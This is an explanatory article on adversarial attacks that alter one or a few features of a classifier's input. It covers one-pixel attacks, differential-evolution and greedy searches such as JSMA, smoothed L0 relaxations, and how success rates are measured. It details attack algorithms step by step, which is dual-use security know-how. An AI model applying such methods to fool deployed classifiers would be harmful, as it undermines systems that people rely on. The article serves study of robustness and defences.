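# Adversarial attacks that change one feature or a few features of a classifier's input

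## What is an attack on one feature or a few features?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort photographs into cats, dogs and frogs, emails into spam and not spam, or loan applications into approve and refuse. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier put it in the wrong class. Most research on these attacks is about very small changes spread across the whole input. In a few-feature attack, the attacker changes only one feature or a handful of features, such as pixels, words or fields of a record, but may set each to any allowed value.

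The idea is older than modern neural networks. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates early examples of attacks on a classifier's input to 1988. It also cites work from 2004 on linear classifiers in spam filters, which spammers could evade by adding a few innocent words to a message. About ten years later, researchers found a similar weakness in deep neural networks for images, and in 2017 a team in Japan showed that changing one pixel was sometimes enough to make such a network misclassify an image.

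### Scores, margins and adversarial examples

A classifier takes in a list of numbers. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier as a function that turns such a list into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, because each of its 1,024 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value, usually between 0 and 1.

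Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat the scores 4.1 for cat, 3.6 for dog and −1.0 for frog. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, here 0.5. If f_j(x) is the score of class j on input x, and y is the correct class, then

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), with the maximum over all j other than y.

The prediction is wrong when the margin is negative, so the attacker tries to push the margin below zero. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another.

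An input that the attacker has pushed across the boundary is an adversarial example, though researchers define the term in slightly different ways. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) give three definitions in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. The first requires the prediction on the altered input to differ from the prediction on the original, the second from the true class of the altered input, and the third from the true class of the original. For an accurate classifier, these definitions nearly coincide as long as the change is too small to alter the input's true class. That condition may not hold even when an attack changes only a few features. One black pixel doesn't turn a cat into a dog, but replacing "good" with "awful" in a film review may turn praise into a complaint, and then the classifier should change its answer.

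### What counts as one feature

A feature is one unit of the input that the attacker may change, and it can consist of several numbers. In an image, the unit is a pixel, which has three colour values. Changing all three counts as one change, so a one-pixel attack on a 32 by 32 image alters up to three of the image's 3,072 numbers.

In a sentence, the unit is a word or a character. Text classifiers typically replace each word with a list of numbers, called its embedding. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) point out in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* that replacing a few words is then much the same problem as changing a few pixels, provided each word's embedding doesn't depend on the other words. The difference is that an embedding contains more numbers than a pixel has colour values.

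Features are harder to count in a record, which mixes numerical fields, such as income, with categorical ones, such as state of residence. Software commonly stores a categorical field as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the category. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field that goes from [0,1,0] to [1,0,0], where changing one field changes two stored numbers. The stored numbers must also keep adding up to 1, a rule that attacks built for images don't enforce. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that one such attack, run on records without the rule added, produced values as high as 247,739 in a categorical field, where every stored number should be 0 or 1.

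### Two kinds of small change

Whether a change is "small" depends on how one measures it, and three measures matter here.

- **L∞ distance** is the largest change to any single number.
- **L2 distance** is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares and take the root.
- **L0 distance**, also called Hamming distance, is the number of features that differ, however large each difference is.

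An attacker with an L∞ or L2 limit may change every feature, but only slightly. An attacker with an L0 limit may change at most k features, each by any amount within the allowed range. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), which made the one-pixel case famous, describes its setting as the opposite of the usual one for this reason.

An image of three grey pixels can be pictured as a point inside a cube, with one axis for each pixel. An L∞ limit lets the attacker move the point within a small box around it, and an L2 limit within a small ball. An attacker who can change only one pixel can move the point along any one of three straight lines, each parallel to an edge of the cube and extending to its walls. An attacker who can change two pixels can move it within any one of three planes. For images with more pixels, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe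 the permitted region as a union of flat slices, one for each set of pixels the attacker might choose.

The region of inputs permitted under an L0 limit is not convex, so a point halfway between two permitted inputs may be forbidden. If one image has only pixel A changed and another has only pixel B changed, the image halfway between them has both pixels changed, which exceeds a budget of one. This matters because the standard L∞ and L2 attacks take many small steps while staying inside a convex region. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which introduces a new attack on pixels, notes that those tools have no direct counterpart under an L0 limit, where even a single permitted change is large.

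It also means that resistance to one kind of change does not measure resistance to the other. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that comparing an L∞ defence with an L0 defence is not meaningful.

### A linear example

A simple classifier shows how the two kinds of change differ. It has two classes and 1,000 features, each between 0 and 1. Its margin is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. The margin on the input being attacked is 0.49. Assume that every feature of this input is at the end of its range that most favors the correct class, so the attacker can change each one by up to 1.

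The attacker could shift every feature by 0.025, down where its weight is positive and up where its weight is negative. In an ordinary digital image, 0.025 is about six of the 255 brightness steps. Each shift lowers the margin by only 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.0005, but the 1,000 shifts together lower it by 0.50, to −0.01, which changes the classifier's answer.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form of this argument. The total effect is the size of the shift times the average size of a weight times the number of features, so it grows with the number of features even if the shift stays the same size. This requires shifting each feature in the worst direction. If a coin toss decided whether each feature went up or down, the same shift of 0.025 would typically move the margin by only about 0.016. They also showed the effect on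 a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%.

If the attacker has an L0 budget instead, moving one feature across its entire range lowers the margin by at most 0.02. After 24 such changes the margin falls from 0.49 to 0.01, and the 25th takes it to −0.01. If the features had started in the middle of their range, each change would have lowered the margin by half as much, and the attacker would have needed 50. But if one of the 1,000 weights were 0.6 rather than 0.02, with the constant adjusted to keep the initial margin at 0.49, changing that feature alone would take the margin to −0.11.

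| Change | Features changed (L0) | L2 distance | Largest change (L∞) | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature by 0.025 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.025 | −0.01 |
| 25 features across their full range | 25 | 5 | 1 | −0.01 |
| One feature of weight 0.6 across its full range | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.11 |

For a linear function, finding the worst few-feature change requires no search. Deng and colleagues explain that one calculates the most that changing each feature within its range could lower the function, then adds up the k largest amounts. The strength of a few-feature attack therefore depends on how unevenly influence is spread over the features, while the strength of a shift to every feature depends on how many features there are. Adding 9,000 more features of weight 0.02 would make the shift of 0.025 ten times as powerful but would not help an attacker who can change only one feature.

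Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained classifiers on the same pictures at several resolutions and found that the L2 distortion needed to fool them generally shrank as resolution rose. This supports the role of dimension in L2 attacks, but the finding doesn't by itself carry over to L0 attacks.

Deep networks are not linear, so the linear example applies to them only to a limited extent. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are more non-linear in the direction from an image to its adversarial version than in a random direction. A linear approximation is even less accurate for few-feature attacks, because changing a feature across its full range goes far beyond the neighbourhood where the approximation holds.

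*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of fully changing one more pixel partway through an attack. The gradient is the list of rates at which the margin changes as each input value changes slightly. On nine attack-resistant models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 photographs, the correlation between predicted and actual effect was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five models for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, it was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the size of the prediction was nearly useless. Adding up the k largest predicted effects therefore won't reliably find the worst change to a real network's input.

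### Counting the combinations

An attacker could instead try every possible change, which is feasible for one pixel. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels, so trying only the eight extreme colours (red, green and blue each set to 0 or 1) at every pixel means testing 8,192 altered images. At 10,000 images a second, that takes less than a second. Trying all 16.8 million colours that a standard pixel can take would need about 20 days per image.

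The number of sets of pixels grows very fast with the budget:

| Pixels changed | Sets of pixels among 1,024 | Images to test with eight colours per pixel | Time at 10,000 images a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 8,192 | under 1 second |
| 2 | 523,776 | 33.5 million | 56 minutes |
| 5 | 9.3 trillion | 300 quadrillion | nearly a million years |

And eight colours is already a shortcut, since on a non-linear model the most damaging colour may lie somewhere in between.

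A sentence has few word positions, but each position has many possible values. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) worked with a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and sentences averaging 30 words, which gives 900,000 possible one-word substitutions per sentence. Testing them all is manageable for one sentence, but their datasets of about 10,000 sentences would require nine billion tests, and they judged brute force too slow. If two words can change, a single sentence has around 390 billion variants. Attackers who change more than one or two features therefore rely on search algorithms that test a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

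### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong class chosen by the attacker, which is at least as hard. To measure untargeted success on CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for each wrong class, and counted the untargeted attack as a success if any of the nine worked.

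Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, which in practice means the attacker can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The output may be a score for each class or only the final label, and an attack is harder with only the label. White-box tests are useful even when no real attacker would have full knowledge, because they come closer to the worst case.

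### Success rate and robust accuracy

Two numbers dominate the reporting of results, and it is easy to misread one as the mirror image of the other. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly and still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose prediction the attack changes, and papers disagree about which inputs belong in the count. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count only inputs that the model got right to begin with, as does *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019). With that convention,

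robust accuracy = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, instead count changed predictions over all inputs, including those the model already got wrong. Under their definition, the two numbers add up to 100% only if the model classifies every unaltered input correctly.

An attack's success rate is hard to compare with other results unless its denominator and the model's ordinary accuracy are also reported. For example, suppose two models are tested on 1,000 images. Model A classifies 900 correctly, and an attack flips 450 of those. Model B classifies 600 correctly, and the attack flips 180. Counting only the images that were classified correctly at the start, the success rate is 50% against A and 30% against B, which makes B look much safer. But A has the higher robust accuracy, because it still classifies 450 images (45%) correctly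 under attack, while B classifies 420 (42%). The success rate against a single model also depends on how it is calculated. For A, it is 50% of the initially correct images, 45% if the same 450 flips are divided by all 1,000 images, and 55% if the 100 images that A had wrong from the start also count as successes.

Both numbers also depend on how good the attack is. A search can miss a damaging change, so the robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as Djilani and colleagues stress. Only an exhaustive check or a mathematical proof, called a certificate, can rule out every damaging change within the budget.

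## How often does changing one pixel change the answer?

For most convolutional networks tested (networks that scan an image with small filters), changing one pixel changes the answer on roughly 13% to 35% of small photographs. For LeNet, one of the earliest such networks, the rate is about 60%. The usually quoted figure of 68% comes from an experiment on degraded images, including some that the networks had already got wrong. There is little evidence on larger photographs and almost none on vision transformers.

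In December 2016, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* introduced the term "critical pixel" for a pixel that can force an error when it alone is changed. It gave examples, in some of which a person can spot the altered pixel. Su and colleagues point out that this paper did not measure how often one pixel is enough, and that it went on to an attack that changes about 30 of an image's 1,024 pixels. Their own October 2017 paper, whose attack made the question famous, reported those rates.

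### How the attack searches

Su and colleagues worked in a black-box setting, with access to the probability that a network assigned to each class. They chose the pixel and its new colour using differential evolution, a general-purpose search method that improves a pool of candidate solutions by combining them.

1. Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates.
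2. The attacker applies each candidate to the original image, submits the result to the network and notes how well it did. On CIFAR-10, a candidate's fitness was the probability of the wrong class that the attacker wanted. On ImageNet it was the probability of the true class, and lower was better.
3. For each of the 400 candidates, the attacker produces a "child" by combining three randomly chosen members of the pool.
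4. Each child competes only with its own parent, and the fitter of the two stays in the pool. A strong candidate therefore can't take over the whole pool at once, which keeps the search from settling too early on one part of the image.
5. The cycle repeats for up to 100 generations. It stops early if the wanted class passes 50% on CIFAR-10, or if the true class falls below 5% on ImageNet.

The standard rule for producing a child from three candidates a, b and c is

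child = a + F × (b − c),

where F is a fixed scale, here 0.5. Take a = (10, 12, 200, 40, 90), b = (20, 8, 250, 100, 30) and c = (14, 10, 130, 60, 50). Half the difference between b and c is (3, −1, 60, 20, −10), so the child is (13, 11, 260, 60, 80). It lies close to a in the image and has a redder colour, with the 260 cut back to the maximum of 255. While the candidates are still scattered, the differences between them are large and the search takes big steps. As they gather around a promising pixel, the steps shrink.

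Su and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign between b and c, which is almost certainly a misprint. With the same three candidates, that would give (27, 21, 390, 120, 130). Adding positive numbers can only raise the values, and the average child would have twice the values of the average candidate, so the search would move towards one corner of the image and the colour white. A follow-up paper, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018), describes the step in words as adding a scaled difference, but prints the plus sign again.

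With 400 candidates and 100 generations, one attack can use about 40,000 queries. On CIFAR-10 the average was between 12,400 and 20,000, depending on the network. Trying each of the eight extreme colours at every pixel would take only 8,192 queries, so the method has no obvious advantage over this crude search for changing a single pixel in images this small.

### The rates in the 2017 paper

Su and colleagues attacked three kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They ran the experiment first on a version of the test set from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, and later on the original test set. The table gives untargeted success rates.

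| | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle images, differential evolution | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle images, random search | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Original test set, differential evolution | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

The random search repeatedly changed a random pixel to a random colour and kept the best result. On the all-convolutional network, it succeeded almost three quarters as often as differential evolution, so a damaging pixel was easy to find by chance in those images. On VGG16, it succeeded only a quarter as often. It is unclear how many pixel changes the random search tested, because the paper mentions both 100 attempts per image and an equal allowance of 80,000 evaluations for the two methods.

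Forcing a particular wrong answer was much harder. On the Kaggle images, 17% to 23% of targeted attacks succeeded, so an average image could be pushed into about two of the nine wrong classes. On the original test set, only 4% to 6% succeeded, but Su and colleagues also ran the targeted search there with a smaller pool and half as many generations.

They also tried changing more pixels in the Kaggle images. Changing three pixels gave an untargeted success rate of 86.53% and a targeted rate of 40.57%, while changing five gave 86.34% and 44.00%. The near tie in the untargeted rates is hard to interpret because the results table lists the three-pixel attack under the all-convolutional network and the five-pixel attack under Network in Network, but the text describes both as attacks on the all-convolutional network.

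For ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet, a network from 2012, and reported a success rate of 16.04%. This rests on only 150 images. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.16 × 0.84/150), or about 3 percentage points. A 95% interval therefore runs from about 10% to 22%. (The nearest whole number of images is 24, which would be 16.00%, so the actual count must have differed slightly from the one stated.)

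The 16% must be the share of predictions that changed, or a rate among correctly classified images only, rather than the share of wrong answers after the attack. AlexNet's accuracy was 57.26%, so it should have misclassified roughly 43% of the images even before the attack. The 16% probably underestimates how many images have a pixel that can change the answer, because the search used the same number of queries as on CIFAR-10, though the images had 50 times as many pixels.

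### Why the two CIFAR-10 results differ

One cause of the fall from 69% to 23% on the same type of network is the choice of images to attack. On the original test set, Su and colleagues used only images that the network classified correctly. On the Kaggle set, they used all images and treated the network's prediction as the true label. An attack on a misclassified image therefore counted as a success if it changed the network's answer, and the network often gives its top two classes similar scores on such images.

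Misclassified images can account for only part of the gap, though. The all-convolutional network had a reported accuracy of 86.94%, so about 13% of its images would have been misclassified at the start. Even if the attack changed the answer on every one of them, it must also have changed the answer on 64% of the correctly classified images to reach the overall rate of 68.71%. That 64% is nearly three times the rate on the original test set. To explain the whole gap, misclassified images would have to make up between 47% and 60% of the sample, depending on the network.

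The other cause is the images themselves. Su and colleagues noticed that the Kaggle set contains duplicated, rotated, clipped and blurred pictures, and some with random bad pixels. According to *Image Classification (CIFAR-10) on Kaggle*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, only 10,000 of the competition's 300,000 test images count towards the score. The other 290,000 are extra images, included to make it hard to cheat by labelling the test set by hand. A random sample of 500 would contain about 17 images that count.

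Networks are less confident on degraded pictures, so their margins are smaller and changing one pixel can more easily change the answer. They may also have misclassified far more of the fillers than their reported accuracy suggests. We can't separate the two effects without labels for the fillers, but in either case the poor quality of the images causes most of the gap.

The 23% to 35% on the original test set is the better estimate of how often one pixel turns a correct classification into a wrong one, because the Kaggle figures describe a network's behaviour on one undocumented mixture of damage. Su and colleagues defended the Kaggle set as more practical, since real images contain unknown noise. They have a point, as blurred or damaged pictures from a camera may well be easier to attack. The rates on the original test set come from 500 images for each network and have a sampling error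 of about four points either way, so the difference between Network in Network and VGG16 could be chance.

Small differences in procedure don't seem to matter much. Su and colleagues measured untargeted success on the original test set once by attacking directly and once from the results of the targeted attacks. The two results were within about three points of each other for every network. They also modified two of the networks slightly between the experiments, which might have had some effect.

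### The headline figure

The main success rate reported in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* changed between versions of the paper. An early survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), gives it as 70.97%, with an average confidence of 97.47% in the wrong answer. A later version of *One Pixel Attack* gives 68.36%, and the abstract of the latest version gives 67.97%.

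The last two figures are averages over the three networks on the Kaggle images. The mean of 68.71%, 72.85% and 63.53% is 68.36%. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) quotes 71.66% instead of 72.85%, which lowers the mean to 67.97%. The revisions are small compared with the gap between the Kaggle images and the original test set, but the Kaggle average appeared in the abstract and spread from there to the rest of the literature. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) still gives "up to 68%" as the early result for CIFAR-10.

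Su and colleagues also overstate their lower figures in one table caption. The table lists success rates of 35.20% and 31.40%, but they conclude in the caption that one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images".

### How large the change is

A one-pixel attack usually changes the pixel's colour by a large amount. On the Kaggle images, the average change to each colour channel was 123 levels out of 255 for the all-convolutional network, 133 for Network in Network and 145 for VGG16. For AlexNet it was 158. Two brightness levels picked at random differ by 85 on average, so these changes are larger than random replacement would produce. On a 32 by 32 image, someone who looks closely can often see a bright dot.

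In their 2018 follow-up, Su and colleagues acknowledged that a single altered pixel can be hard to hide because the whole change is concentrated in one place. They then allowed the attack to alter five pixels and penalised large colour changes during the search. The average change fell to between 15 and 23 levels per channel. The attack still succeeded on 78.24% of images for the all-convolutional network, 72.29% for Network in Network and 61.28% for VGG16. An attacker who wants to avoid notice may therefore do better to change several pixels slightly than to change one pixel a lot.

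### Replications on small images

Two later experiments give a firmer estimate of the one-pixel success rate on CIFAR-10. *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019) used the original search settings on 5,000 images and counted a success only if the network had classified the unaltered image correctly. The attack succeeded on 1,638 images (33%) for a ResNet and 2,934 (59%) for LeNet. A ResNet is a deep network with shortcuts between its layers, a much more modern design than LeNet. With this many images, sampling error is only about 1.3 percentage points. Vargas and Su were two of the three original authors, so this is a larger repetition by the same group rather than an independent check.

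The programmer Hyperparticle independently checked the attack by reimplementing it in *one-pixel-attack-keras* and running it against seven networks, with 100 images for each and up to 75 generations.

| Network | Accuracy | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 74.9% | 63% | 92% | 93% |
| Pure convolutional network | 88.8% | 13% | 58% | 63% |
| Network in Network | 90.8% | 34% | 73% | 73% |
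| ResNet | 92.3% | 34% | 79% | 79% |
| DenseNet | 94.7% | 31% | 71% | 69% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.3% | 19% | 58% | 65% |
| CapsNet | 79.8% | 19% | 39% | 36% |

The one-pixel rates are close to those from the other careful measurements. ResNet's rate is 34%, against 33% from Vargas and Su; LeNet's is 63%, against 59%; and Network in Network's is 34%, against 35.20% on the original test set. Only LeNet's rate is near 68%.

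Accuracy is a poor guide to which networks resist the attack. Wide ResNet is the most accurate of the seven and has a low one-pixel rate, but the pure convolutional network has a lower rate despite being 6.5 points less accurate. Hyperparticle calls CapsNet, which groups its units into "capsules", more resilient to the one-pixel attack than all the others. The table supports this at three and five pixels, but at one pixel CapsNet ties with Wide ResNet and does worse than the pure convolutional network. With 100 images per network, the sampling error is about ±9 points for a rate of 34% and ±7 points for a rate of 13%, so differences of a few points mean little.

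For two networks, the success rate falls slightly when the limit rises from three pixels to five. A perfect search could never do worse on the same images with the higher limit, because that limit also allows every three-pixel change. Either the samples of 100 images differed or the search worked less well in the larger space. Because the search can miss changes that would alter the classifier's answer, all these rates are lower bounds.

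For small grey images, a search can test every possible one-pixel change. *AESOP* (2023) tried every brightness value at every pixel on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, which gives about 200,000 altered versions per digit. One of the three networks tested had an ordinary error rate of 0.22% and was vulnerable to a one-pixel change on 2.16% of the images. Across the three networks, the one-pixel rate was 3 to 10 times the ordinary error rate. These one-pixel rates are far below those for CIFAR-10, probably because digits are much easier to tell apart and few lie near a decision boundary.

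In the exhaustive search, damaging changes also came in clusters. Testing only every second pixel in each direction would have found 94.53% of them. Testing only every fifth brightness value would have found 99.02%, so on MNIST a damaging change seldom depends on one exact brightness. Few of the damaging changes were at the edges of the image.

### Larger images and newer networks

Beyond small images, figures for changing exactly one pixel are scarce, and the names of attacks can mislead. *Pixle* (2022), which introduced an attack that rearranges pixels, compares it with a method called "OnePixel" that, according to the results table, changes five pixels. It reports success rates for OnePixel of 64.7% against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 47.7% against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The 47.7% therefore doesn't show that ResNet-50 is three times as vulnerable to a one-pixel change as AlexNet. A closer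 comparison is the 2018 follow-up by Su and colleagues, which changed five pixels and altered AlexNet's answer on 31.87% of ImageNet validation images, though it also penalised large colour changes.

Morshed and colleagues list a medical imaging test in which a one-pixel attack reduced a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy from 88% to 69%. If the attack only turned right answers into wrong ones, it changed the answer for 19 of every 88 correctly classified images, or 22%, which is in the same range as the results on CIFAR-10. One result isn't enough to generalize about medical classifiers, since they vary in image size, number of classes and how similar the classes are.

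Morshed and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2026 and selected 32 studies of one-pixel attacks. Most used small standard datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the reviewers rated only four as having high dataset diversity. They judged 28 of the 32 reproducible, but only two came with complete code. In the measurements above, the attack fails on most images except in tests on LeNet or the Kaggle images, which doesn't support the claim in the review's abstract that altering one pixel can "reliably" cause confident misclassification.

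The largest gap concerns vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. Morshed and colleagues found virtually no standardised measurements of one-pixel attacks on them. They also found virtually none for Swin transformers, a variant that compares patches within local windows, or for the image-processing part of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Many current image systems therefore use kinds of network that have no established one-pixel success rate. The reviewers note that this lack of data is not evidence that transformers are more or less vulnerable than convolutional networks.

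The lack of figures has little to do with how much computation the attack takes. In *RISOPA*, Nam, Kim and colleagues replaced differential evolution with a search that climbs the gradient and found one-pixel flips significantly faster. Morshed and colleagues put the speed-up at as much as 57-fold.

### Does the changed pixel survive?

Nearly all of these experiments assume that the attacker can edit the exact grid of numbers that enters the network. Su and colleagues converted the ImageNet photographs from JPEG to a lossless format and resized them to 227 by 227 pixels before changing a pixel, so the altered pixel never had to survive compression or resizing. They noted that preparing the images differently could change the success rate, and left that for later work.

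An attacker who uploads a photograph to an online service usually has less control, because the service resizes it first. Suppose the service shrinks a picture from 1,135 pixels across to 227. If it averages, each new pixel is the mean of a block of 25 old ones. A change of 158 levels, the average in the AlexNet experiment, falls to about 6, and even a change from black to white falls to about 10. If the service instead copies one old pixel from each block, only a change to the copied pixel survives, and it keeps its full size. An attacker who knows the method can pick a pixel that will be copied, while one who guesses has a 1 in 25 chance.

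Smoothing disrupts a one-pixel change even more. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, typically nine pixels, and one extreme value among nine has little effect on the middle one. JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually rounding the finest patterns most coarsely. A single odd pixel contributes a little to almost all the patterns, so strong compression tends to blur and weaken it.

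A successful one-pixel attack usually fails if the change is moved, even to an adjacent pixel. Vargas and Su took each successful attack and applied the same colour change to a different pixel of the same image. At a random position, it still worked only 3.1% of the time for ResNet and 4.9% for LeNet. At one of the eight adjacent pixels, it worked 31.3% and 33.1% of the time, which is high for a change that wasn't chosen for that position. They attribute the higher rate at adjacent pixels to the network's filters, which cover several neighbouring pixels at once.

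Researchers have tested several kinds of image processing as defences. Su and colleagues did not expect their attack to evade detection by smoothing or colour reduction any better than other few-pixel attacks do, but noted that the extra step takes time and may reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt compared spatial smoothing, data augmentation and adding Gaussian noise on the same three types of network as the 2017 paper, and found that adding noise could work quite poorly. According to Morshed and colleagues, the benefit of JPEG compression, smoothing and similar steps varies widely with the domain and the type of image.

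There is no standard figure for the share of one-pixel attacks that still work after the image is resized or compressed. The share would depend on whether the attacker's search accounts for that processing. If the attacker finds the pixel first and the service compresses the image afterwards, many attacks should fail. If the attacker can query the complete service, the search scores each candidate after processing, so it will favour pixels and colours that still change the answer.

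## How do attacks find the few features to change?

An attacker who can change at most k features has to choose which ones to change and what values to give them. The first choice is by far the harder one. The strongest attacks on images start with k random pixels, swap some for others, and keep a swap only if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake. The gradient is useful for finding candidate swaps but too unreliable for choosing which ones to keep.

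### Positions and colours

Few colours are worth trying at a given pixel. Several of the best attacks try only the eight whose red, green and blue values are each at their minimum or maximum. If the classifier's margin depended linearly on the pixel's values, these eight would always include the most damaging colour.

Choosing which pixels to change is difficult because there are so many possible combinations. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet, has 50,176 pixels, and there are about 10^170 ways to choose 50 of them. The effect of changing a pixel also depends on which others have already changed, so the 50 pixels that do the most damage individually may not do the most damage together. And because a pixel is either in the chosen set or not, a gradient method can't move gradually from one set to another.

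### Greedy attacks, 2015 and 2016

An obvious shortcut is to add pixels a few at a time, always taking the ones that look best at that moment. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, did this with gradients. Their method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), is a targeted white-box attack. For each pixel i it calculates a_i, the rate at which the target class's score rises as the pixel gets brighter, and b_i, the rate at which the other classes' scores change in total. The pixel's saliency is

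S(i) = a_i × |b_i| if a_i is positive and b_i is negative, and 0 otherwise.

JSMA looks for pixels where an increase would raise the target class's output (at a rate a > 0) and lower the total output of the other classes (at a rate b < 0). Few single pixels meet both conditions, so it looks for the best pair and adds the two pixels' rates. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each has a saliency of zero because it fails one condition, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, for a saliency of 4.5 × 5.9, or about 26.6.

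JSMA turns both pixels fully white, recalculates the gradients and repeats until the network outputs the target class. It never undoes a change, so a bad early choice permanently uses up part of the budget.

On MNIST digits, Papernot and colleagues' attack made the network output the chosen wrong digit in 97.1% of attempts, including attempts on digits the network had already misclassified. The attack could change up to 112 of the 784 pixels, and successful attempts changed 32 on average. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time.

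JSMA's search for the best pair of pixels scales badly with image size. An image of a digit has about 307,000 pairs, but a 224 by 224 photograph has 1.26 billion, and JSMA repeats the search after every change.

*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, from December 2016, used a greedy search that needs no gradients:

1. Pick 10% of the image's pixels at random.
2. Change each of them alone, by a large amount, and note the probability that the network still gives to the true class.
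3. Take the five pixels that lower this probability most and change them permanently, by a smaller amount that keeps them within the allowed range.
4. In the next round, test only pixels in small squares around those five. Continue for up to 150 rounds.

(The printed algorithm sorts the pixels in the wrong direction, which would select the least damaging ones, but the explanation beside it makes the intention clear.)

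On one ImageNet network, this search raised the error rate from 58.3% to 93.6%. Assuming it corrected none of the network's mistakes, it succeeded on about 85% of the images that the network had classified correctly. Successful attacks changed about 216 pixels on average. Only about 23% of the chosen pixels were among the 10% with the largest gradients, so picking pixels by gradient size would have been better than chance but would have missed most of the pixels that the search chose.

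### Replacing the count with something smooth

The L0 distance counts how many features change, not by how much, so its gradient can't guide an optimiser. Several attacks therefore replace it with a quantity that varies smoothly, called a relaxation.

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, from 2017, first finds a small L2 change that may involve every pixel. It then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the gradient by the change, and restores the pixels that contribute least. It repeats these steps with the remaining pixels until it can no longer fool the network. The attack is slow because it solves a new optimisation problem in every round. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) improved JSMA by weighting its saliencies with the class probabilities and the pixel values. The improved versions ran more than 50 times faster than Carlini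 and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10.

SparseFool, from 2019, treats the decision boundary near the image as flat and searches for a change that crosses it with a small L1 distance, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes to the features. In the linear example at the start, with one weight of 0.6 and the rest 0.02, lowering the margin by 0.49 requires an L1 distance of 0.82 if only the strong feature changes and 24.5 if only the weak ones do. Keeping the L1 distance small therefore tends to limit the changes to a few influential features, at least when the boundary is close to flat.

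Sigma-zero, from 2025, minimises a smooth stand-in for the L0 count itself. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, built a related attack on this one:

smoothed count = sum over all features of 1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the change to a feature and σ sets how sharp the count is. With σ = 0.1, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.005, a change of 0.1 as 0.39 and a change of 0.5 as almost exactly 1. A smaller σ brings the sum closer to the true count but leaves less of a slope for the optimiser to follow.

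These attacks look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, rather than the most damaging change within a fixed budget, so their success rates are easy to misread. Heshmati and colleagues report 100% success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but their attack can change as many pixels as it needs, so the number of pixels changed is more informative. Zhong and Liu (2024) note in *Sparse-PGD* that SparseFool becomes drastically weaker if its changes have to fit a fixed budget.

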